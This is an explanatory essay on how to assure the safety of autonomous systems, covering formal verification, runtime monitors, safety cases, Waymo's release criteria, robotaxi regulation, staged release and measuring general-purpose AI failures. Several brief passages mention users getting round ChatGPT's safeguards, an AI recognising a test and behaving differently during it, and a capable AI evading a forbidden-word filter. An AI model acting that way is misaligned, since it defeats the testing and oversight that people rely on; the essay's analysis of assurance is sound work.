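A more developed example from aviation is ACAS X, a family of systems built for the US Federal Aviation Administration that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The advice comes from a large table that a computer calculates in advance. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved at which positions and speeds each piece of advice is safe, provided that the pilot follows it and the other aircraft flies as assumed. They compared their theorem with the version of ACAS X then in development and found cases where the two conflicted, which the developers could examine before release.

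The table for the drone version, ACAS Xu, took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its advice. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks, such as the requirement that a network never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly, but there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* avoids checking most of them individually by showing that whole groups are impossible or harmless, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

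Later verifiers can handle much larger networks, although large language models have billions of parameters. For networks that process camera images, writing the requirement is often harder than checking it. An ACAS Xu network receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" in numbers. A camera network receives pixels, and nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove only that the network's answer for a particular image stays the same if each pixel changes by less than a small amount. The proof covers slight noise in that image, but it doesn't show that the network will recognize a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

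In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, researchers applied such methods to a real underwater robot that follows pipes and cables. They verified parts of the overall control system and the neural networks that label the robot's sonar images. They had to supplement the proofs with simulation and with estimates of disturbances such as ocean currents.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can avoid verifying a large learned controller by using runtime assurance, in which a smaller system supervises it. In a car, the main controller drives while a monitor watches for danger, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor detects it. Engineers try to prove that the backup can always reach a safe state after it takes over, whatever the main controller did before.

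The monitor must therefore act early enough. In the dry-road example, it could hand over control when the gap fell to 40.4 metres. If the monitor took an extra 0.1 seconds to react, it would have to hand over at 43.5 metres.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear storage site. Its supervisor has three modes. It slows the robot above one radiation threshold and stops it above a higher one to await retrieval. In both of these modes it ignores the operator's commands, so nobody can override it by mistake. The supervisor is small enough to suit model checking. The researchers used one model checker to test its logic and another to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes.

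This robot is safe once it stops, but a car often isn't. The Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge shows why a robotaxi's backup has to find a suitable place to stop. To do that, the backup needs some of the perception and planning that engineers hoped to leave unverified. The monitor also depends on its sensors. If it uses the same cameras as the main controller, both may fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun.

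Monitors can still expose wrong assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that captures space debris and monitored them in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors caught faults the researchers had deliberately introduced and showed that some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limitations of the real hardware.

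### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general, especially those capable of doing great harm. The proposal requires a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how reliably the AI meets the specification within the world model. The result could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

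The main argument for proving that an autonomous system is safe is that testing cannot give enough assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The world model used in a proof would also make the developer's assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public could challenge them.

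For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full specification for listed scenarios and a smaller set of core requirements for everything else. Monitors would check whether the car was still within its operating domain. They also propose narrower uses, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

#### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

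That plan has changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed worth developing. The agency cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and put the money into tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects. First-phase projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their scheduled end.

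In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She still hopes to return to physical systems, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In November 2026, ARIA was inviting more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the software.

The agency attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the programme has so far produced no example of an AI controlling an energy network under such a guarantee, and it now focuses on an area where a system's surroundings are much easier to model.

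### Objections and replies

#### Harm is hard to specify

A developer might want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. To write this requirement as a formula, they would have to define harm and predict what people would do with the advice. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, may work until a capable AI finds a way to give harmful advice without using any of the words.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but reply that developers can often specify part of safety, that rules can err on the side of caution by forbidding more than necessary, and that most other approaches also need some definition of what the AI should do. The last reply is only partly convincing, because a human tester can recognise harmful advice without first defining harm, while a proof needs the definition from the start.

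Partial specifications are useful but can leave out important harms. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a car should keep a minimum distance from every object while in motion. This rule is simple to write down, but it allows a robotaxi to stop in front of an ambulance.

#### World models may be wrong

Traffic, economies and people may be too complex for any model to predict accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing for a range of behaviour from each person. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show accurate models are possible. They add that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world.

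Assuming a range of behaviour for other road users helps a safety proof only if the range is wide enough to include what people really do and narrow enough to leave the car room to move. Choosing a braking limit for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) involves the same trade-off. An AI's success in the world wouldn't give people a model they could inspect. Tests on real roads also rest on assumptions, but they don't require anyone to describe those roads mathematically.

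The paper gives a formula for how much errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that updates its predictions ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so with an ε of one in a million, the requirement is guaranteed to hold for an hour of driving with a probability of only 96.5%. Guaranteeing that the chance of failure in that hour is at most one in a billion would require an ε of about 1 in 36 trillion. The formula is pessimistic, because most errors in a model would not cause a crash, but someone would still have to estimate ε from data.

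#### Perception has no formal requirement

Seshia and colleagues question whether anyone could write a specification for software that distinguishes humans from other objects. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, and having the car monitor the assumptions on which its safety depends.

This removes the need to define a pedestrian in pixels, but the proof for the whole car still needs an assumption about detection, for instance that the car locates every pedestrian within 50 metres in under 0.3 seconds. The proof is valuable for making this assumption explicit and showing what follows from it. But software will sometimes fail to meet the assumption, and the failure rate can only be estimated statistically, from tests with real pedestrians.

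### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, verification also took specialists years, but in 2026 AI began to do much of this work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, which had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning.

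AI has also verified practical software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. *who watches the watchers* reports that ten agents did this autonomously. The theorem, which de Moura reproduces in a later talk, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original.

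That theorem would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing. The AI's version also passed zlib's tests, which is evidence that it does compress data. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the program didn't compress itself, such as one written by an attacker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of the verified program. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs in code that the proofs don't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs depend on.

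Other results suggest that the cost of verification is falling quickly:

- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes AI agents that wrote more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs with almost no human help, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.
- Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook and proved the translations correct. The company estimates that verification alone would have taken people two and a half years of work, although textbook statements are simpler than a car's software.
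- In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Anthropic's Claude Code proved programs correct against reliable specifications for 87.5% of the problems in a benchmark.

Claude also wrote its own specifications for that benchmark. They were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but an automatic comparison with reference specifications accepted only 81.3% on the error-free part of the benchmark. A proof checker cannot settle such disagreements, because it confirms only that the program meets the specification it is given. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) also note in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that language models translate written requirements into formal logic with limited accuracy. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine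 carefully.

Cheaper proofs would help a robotaxi company most with software updates. The company cannot drive 275 million miles to test each monthly version, but it may be able to prove each time that the monitor and backup controller are correct. It could then add the updated proofs directly to its safety case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make it affordable to verify many components that were previously too expensive, but says that verification cannot remove every risk.

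VP ≠ VNP is a statement about mathematics, so a correct proof settles it. Applying a theorem about braking distances to real cars also requires measurements of brakes, tyres and roads, which AI cannot derive from logic. But engineers can use the theorem to work out what to measure. In the dry-road example, a robotaxi that follows the rule can hit the car in front only if an assumption fails, for instance if that car brakes harder than 8 m/s². Such failures should be much more common than crashes, because most happen when the gap is longer than the minimum and end harmlessly. A fleet can record these failures on every trip. To show with 95% confidence that cars in front brake harder than 8 m/s² in fewer than 1 in 100,000 hard stops, the fleet would have to record 300,000 hard stops with none above that limit.

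Perception failures are harder to count, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not record the failure. Engineers can have people label a sample of the recordings and compare their labels with what the car detected, but this will miss anyone the cameras did not capture.

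## Combining the evidence and releasing in stages

A company ready to launch a robotaxi service may have a crash count, simulation results, thousands of passed scenarios and a proof about its backup brakes. No formula combines these into a single probability of harm. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) consider such a figure out of reach for now. Companies and regulators instead use a safety case, which explains why the evidence as a whole justifies a release.

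### Building a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "these cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do". The company presents evidence and an argument for why it supports the claim. Engineers also record defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false even if the evidence is accurate. They can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or accept it openly as residual risk.

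Suppose a company wants to run 50 driverless taxis for six months in one district of a city, in dry weather, on streets with a 25 mph limit. Human drivers there have three injury crashes per million miles. The company's main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk, and it divides this claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The cars stay in the district and stop driving if it rains | Route checks and tests of rain detection | A shower may start where there is nowhere to pull over |
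| They have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers | 2 million test miles without an injury crash | Test operators may have prevented some crashes |
| They avoid crashes when other people make mistakes | 5,000 simulated scenarios | The list may lack some kinds of mistake |
| A backup stops the car safely if the main software fails | A proof, and measurements of the brakes | Leaves or spilled oil may weaken braking |

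The test miles included no injury crashes, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per million miles, half the human rate. To address the doubt about operators, engineers replay every takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done alone. The claim still holds if one takeover would have ended in an injury crash, which raises the bound to 2.4 per million, but it fails if two would have, because the bound is then 3.2.

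A reviewer can also question whether the four claims are enough. All four could be true of a car that blocks ambulances, so the company needs a fifth claim about emergency vehicles.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

The takeover replays and the 5,000 scenarios both depend on the company's simulator. If its simulated pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, both results may be too favorable.

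Suppose a safe car always passes both of two sets of tests, and an unsafe car passes each set 10% of the time. An assessor who starts with even odds that the car is safe would put the chance that it is unsafe at 9% after it passes one set. If the two sets are independent, an unsafe car passes both 1% of the time, and a second pass lowers the assessor's estimate that the car is unsafe to 1%.

Now suppose that both sets use the same model of pedestrians, and that for 5% of unsafe cars, tests using this model cannot reveal the danger at all. As before, 10% of unsafe cars pass each set, but 5.3% pass both. After two passes, the chance that the car is unsafe is 5%, and it would stay above 4.7% however many more tests used the same pedestrian model. A track test with dummies would be worth more, because it does not use the model. Engineers can find such overlaps by listing the assumptions behind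 each piece of evidence and looking for repeats.

### UL 4600 and confirmation bias

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. Its main author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, from dirty sensors to maintenance mistakes. A company that leaves out a required topic has to explain why. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, a company that claims its cars detect cyclists at 50 metres has to keep checking this in service.

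The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so a company could follow it and still choose too lenient a target. An assessor would, however, see what the target was.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

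Her concern had a recent precedent. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

The usual recommendation is to have someone independent review the safety case. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, and Waymo assigns its safety case to certified safety experts who did not develop the methods they describe. The owners of those methods check the description for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Recording doubts also helps, because it gives engineers a reason to look for weaknesses.

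Formal independence is not enough, however. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving the work without properly reading the reports. Waymo's reviewers are all employees. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that without meaningful outside evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A reviewer is more likely to find faults if the company cannot dismiss the reviewer and must hand over its raw data, including failed tests.

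### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Favarò and colleagues list the criteria that Waymo applies before each release. The middle column sorts them by the kind of evidence they mainly use.

| Criterion | Kind | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Procedural | Staff have analysed the hazards and verified the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | Procedural | Staff have assessed weaknesses and dealt with the serious ones |
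| Verification and validation | Procedural | Each requirement has passed its tests, or staff have assessed the risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | Scenario-based | The car does well enough against a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Statistical | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Statistical | Rates of bad stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
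| Rules of the road | Scenario-based and statistical | Scores in groups of scenarios, and how often the car breaks priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Mixed | Experts review results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenario-based | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Procedural | Staff have resolved each software bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
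| Risk management | Procedural | Staff have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" and met the deadlines for dealing with it |
| Field safety | Procedural | Monitoring can find new dangers in service and restrict or suspend it |

Half of the criteria are procedural. They can cover risks that don't show up in crash rates, such as a cyberattack nobody has attempted yet. But staff can complete a hazard analysis and still miss a serious hazard.

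Passing all twelve criteria is also much weaker evidence than twelve independent passes would be, because several rely on simulation and the one for vulnerable road users reuses results from the others. Waymo combines its methods mainly so that each can cover what the others miss. That is a good reason to use many methods, but it does not justify multiplying their error rates together.

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, and one threshold appears only as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Until then, outsiders know what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be.

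#### Who decides

Each method has an owner, who reports on the new release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the decision and sets the conditions of release, including the roads and weather the cars may drive in, how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet, and the most miles the fleet may drive in each city.

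No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted releases in the past. The board weighs the results by judgement, so it could excuse a poor result under commercial pressure. Waymo reduces that risk by setting its targets before each evaluation.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says this review comes before any major advance, so the freeway service that California suspended in November 2026 had presumably passed it.

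### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with similar content under different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own law.

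UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July that gives member countries six months to object to No. 185. No. 185 will enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under the rules, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, an organised way of handling safety from development until the vehicles leave service, with regular audits. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, show that its simulations are credible, present a safety case and fit a data recorder. The authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. After release, the manufacturer must notify the authorities promptly of critical events and report broader trends periodically.

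The rules set few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the rules don't specify how many tests would show this.

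This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a freeway truck and a campus shuttle, and it prevents companies from training their software to pass a known list of tests. But two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car, and under mutual recognition, approval from the more lenient one could open other countries' markets to it. In November 2026 the drafters submitted a guidance document meant to make decisions more consistent (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). China has said its national rules will add more detailed provisions.

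The European Commission had already proposed amendments in October. One would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A robotaxi company might need such a plan if a faulty update stopped all its cars in a city at once.

### What California's 50,000 miles show

California sets a minimum mileage. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to launch commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the minimum for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door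 to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause

50,000 × 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0006 deaths

over one phase. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 ÷ 50,000 = 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles,

which is 5,000 times the human rate. Cars 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have a 94% chance of finishing the phase without a death. Even cars 1,000 times as deadly would have a 55% chance. Counting both phases together halves the bound to 2,500 times the human rate, if the two kinds of testing are comparable.

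The mileage is also weak evidence about ordinary crashes. Human drivers in the areas Waymo serves have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or 0.2 in 50,000. Driving that far without one is still consistent with a rate 15 times as high. The requirement can reveal that a car regularly stalls at junctions or brakes for shadows, but not that it is as safe as a human driver.

Most of the assurance must therefore come from the safety case, which under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Companies submit a comprehensive description of the safety case, and the department may consult outside experts. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies do not have to submit all the evidence, which the department considers too technical and bulky. The department can ask for more,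 but a reviewer who sees only the company's description will struggle to detect a badly designed test.

The department also dropped a proposal that companies testing driverless cars submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies had objected that "material" was unclear and the requirement burdensome. They now submit a description with an application or when the department asks for one, so the safety case it has on file may describe an older version of the software.

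### Releasing in stages

Even if nobody can measure the death rate before launch, the company can limit how many people an unsafe car could harm. It can start with a few cars where driving is easy, decide in advance what would make it stop, and expand only after a good result.

In the worked case, 50 cars driving 150 miles a day for 180 days would cover 1.35 million miles. At the bound of 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, the company should expect about three injury crashes. A thousand cars would have about 64 over the same period.

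#### When to stop

Suppose the company believes its cars have one injury crash per million miles, and decides to withdraw them if they have five during the first stage. If that estimate is right, the company has only about a 1% chance of withdrawing them. Human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles. Cars with that rate would have a 38% chance of reaching five, and cars with twice that rate would have a 91% chance. The rule would therefore usually catch a large error in the company's estimate but miss many smaller ones, and it would take effect only after five crashes had hurt people.

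The company also needs triggers based on the kind of event. A single incident may be enough to activate one if it reveals a fault every car shares, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road. Near misses and sudden braking happen more often than injuries, so they can give an earlier warning if the company has evidence linking them to real danger.

A regulator may prefer to reduce a service rather than end it. California's new rules allow the department to limit how many vehicles a company operates, where and how fast they drive, or in what weather.

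#### How one stage supports the next

*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, examines when a clean record justifies expansion. It concludes that the record can support confidence that the next limited period will pass without an accident, which is a weaker claim than saying an autonomous car is as safe as a human driver.

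A simple version of the calculation shows how. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the car has no serious fault, and knows nothing about how often a fault would cause an accident if there were one. Before any driving, the chance of an accident in the first stage could be as high as 10%. Suppose the cars then drive n miles without one. If a faulty car has a probability x of doing this, the chance of an accident in the next m miles is

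0.1 × x × (1 − x^(m/n)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x).

A fault that causes frequent accidents would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes very few probably won't cause one in the next stage. The risk is highest for a fault between these extremes. If the next stage is as long as the record so far, the chance of an accident is at most 2.6%. The upper limit is 0.4% for a stage one-tenth as long and 7.3% for one ten times as long.

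This supports expanding the fleet in proportion to its record, instead of moving from 50 cars to 5,000 after one quiet month. But the calculation depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from design evidence, and on conditions staying the same. Conditions may stay the same when a company adds cars on the same streets, but not when it expands to freeways. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles when a light-vehicle company changes certain operating conditions. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a death cannot rule out a death rate 10,000 times the human one.

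### How much evidence survives a software update

An update affects each kind of evidence differently. Engineers can rerun thousands of simulated scenarios within days, and a proof about the backup controller still holds if the controller's code and the proof's assumptions have not changed. But the road miles were driven by the old version, and nobody can rerun them with the new one.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the goal of a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate, and 90% confident that the update did not make the car worse. The two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the goal. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the new version would then have to drive 112 million miles without a death for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If the assessor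 were 99% confident in the update, 18 million miles would be enough.

Waymo's fleet drove 3.9 million miles a week in spring 2026. At that rate, it would take 29 weeks to drive 112 million miles and less than five weeks to drive 18 million. A company that updates monthly can therefore keep most of its statistical evidence only if it has strong reasons to believe that each update is harmless. Small doubts also accumulate. If the company has a 1% doubt that each update is harmless and gathers no new evidence, 95% confidence could fall to 83% after twelve updates.

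Counting data from earlier versions is easier to justify after a small correction to a speed limit than after retraining a neural network, because the retrained network may behave differently in situations unrelated to the intended change. Favarò and colleagues count such data only where the earlier versions remain relevant to the new one's behaviour.

Waymo also releases new versions to its fleet gradually. If a tenth of the cars had an update, they would drive 390,000 miles a week and, at Waymo's usual rate, have about one injury crash a month. An update that doubled that rate would add only about one more crash a month, which could easily happen by chance. Waymo would therefore have to look for changes in more common events before extending the update to every car.

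### Cruise and honest reporting

Staged release depends on accurate reports from the company, because a regulator can't respond to events it doesn't know about. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in California over inaccurate reporting.

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet during its investigation, and Cruise agreed.

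On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise met the department the next day. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and that nobody had told it about the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

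The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated at Cruise's request, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. Staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and found no evidence of a plan to deceive. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

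One more injury crash would barely have changed Cruise's crash rate after about five million driverless miles. The omission mattered more, because it cast doubt on every other report from the company. If a company reports five injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 15, its cars appear to have 67% fewer. If it left out half of its crashes, the true figure is only 33%, and if it left out two-thirds, its cars crashed as often as human drivers. The omitted details may also be the ones that reveal a fault. A report that the Cruise car had hit a pedestrian and stopped would have left out that it then moved again with someone underneath, which was the mistake most likely to recur.

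Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the miles driven and whether the car had left its operating domain, a system had failed or remote staff were involved. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking. Regulators could compare some of these reports with police, insurance and ambulance records, which would make omissions easier to detect.

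### The cost of waiting

In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves estimated how many more people might die if driverless cars had to meet a very strict safety standard before release. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly driverless cars improved and spread and in how human driving changed. For each future, they multiplied miles driven by the death rate per mile, separately for human drivers and driverless cars, and added up the deaths over several decades.

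Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures. In some, waiting until the cars were almost perfect led to more than half a million additional American deaths over 30 years.

This result depends heavily on later improvement. If driverless cars had replaced every American vehicle overnight, a 10% cut in 37,000 deaths a year would have saved 111,000 lives in 30 years. Most of the half million lives saved must therefore come from cars that become much more than 10% safer, and do so sooner because companies released them early. If a small fleet and good simulation can produce most of the improvement that a large fleet would, delaying the large fleet leads to far fewer additional deaths.

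The model also assumes that the cars are 10% safer at release. Demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator who approves cars on weaker evidence may approve some that are more dangerous than human drivers. The model is a strong argument against waiting for near perfection, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough to start releasing the cars.

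The harm caused by delay is easier to estimate once a fleet has a long record. At Waymo's average rates, its cars would have had about 157 fewer injury crashes in the second quarter of 2026 than human drivers over the same distance. If half the miles were driven without passengers and people would otherwise have driven only the other half, the reduction would be about 62. Blocking that service for three months would therefore do substantial harm.

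#### Consent

Even if early release saves lives overall, it puts people in an experiment they did not agree to join. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, who consents and can leave, a pedestrian cannot opt out of encountering robotaxis and may never ride in one.

Defenders of early release reply that pedestrians did not consent to human drivers either, including learners and bad drivers. Nobody could introduce any new vehicle if every road user had a veto. This is a good answer to a demand for individual consent, but it doesn't settle who may consent on the public's behalf. In August 2023, the state commission approved the expansion of robotaxi services in San Francisco over the opposition of the city's transport agency and fire department. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 52% of American adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles operate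 in their communities, and 21% did not.

The objection is strongest when a company keeps the evidence to itself, because residents and their representatives then cannot judge the risk. If the company published its safety case, stopping rules and incident reports, a city could base its decision on them. A small first stage also limits how many people face the risk before the city or state decides whether to let the service grow.

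## Measuring general-purpose AI when its uses are open-ended

A city can ask a robotaxi company for its crashes per million miles on the city's own streets. General-purpose AI, a model or agent that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list in advance, has no natural unit of use like the mile, and nobody can specify everywhere it will operate. A developer who wants to claim that such a system rarely does harm needs substitutes for the assumptions behind the robotaxi calculations.

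### What to count

The simplest unit of exposure is the prompt, but a prompt may be a one-line question or an instruction that keeps an agent busy for a day. If an agent takes one harmful action in every 10,000, about 1% of its 100-action tasks will include a harmful action. If it finishes ten of these tasks an hour, about 10% of its hours will include one. If the agent worked twice as fast, its rate per task would stay the same, but its hourly rate would almost double. The rate per task allows a fairer comparison with a person doing the same work, while the hourly rate matters more to whoever supervises the agent.

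The operating domain is harder to replace. A robotaxi can reject a route that leaves the approved area, but a chatbot accepts almost any text. Developers can forbid some uses and block some requests. Beyond that, the best substitute is a record of what people have used the system for, but this doesn't limit how they will use it in the future.

There is no single human benchmark either. The right comparison might be a doctor for a medical question, a junior programmer for a coding task, and a web search for much of the rest. Average accuracy can also hide large differences in what people and models find hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both on elementary puzzles, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 91% for individual people, who answered one version of each puzzle. But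 across 19 types of puzzle, the ones people found hardest tended to be easiest for the models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had more trouble counting objects. A model that matches human accuracy overall may therefore fail at tasks its users find easy and don't think to check.

### Ten million tests without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten million prompts, drawn at random from real use, and finds no serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is at most 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. If people send the model 10 billion prompts a day, this still allows

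3 ÷ 10,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 = 3,000 failures a day.

Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 30 billion tests without a failure, as many prompts as the model receives in three days. Whether 3,000 failures would be tolerable depends on their severity, which could range from the nuisance of rude replies to a catastrophe caused by working instructions for a weapon.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. Developers can rarely have people read ten million answers, so they use another AI model as a grader. If the grader detects only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 30,000 a day. False alarms also add work. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a grader that catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag about 1,000 harmless answers and ten harmful ones, and people would have to check them all to find the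 ten.

Evidence accumulates quickly after release when a system is used at large scale. At 10 billion prompts a day, ten million cases take 86 seconds, whereas Waymo needed years to drive 271 million miles. A developer could soon measure all but the rarest failures, but only after those failures had affected real users.

### Average scores and consistency

A high average score does not show that a model will get the same task right every time. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote four versions of each of 136 puzzles and ran 18 models on every version six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version of a puzzle four times.

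| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
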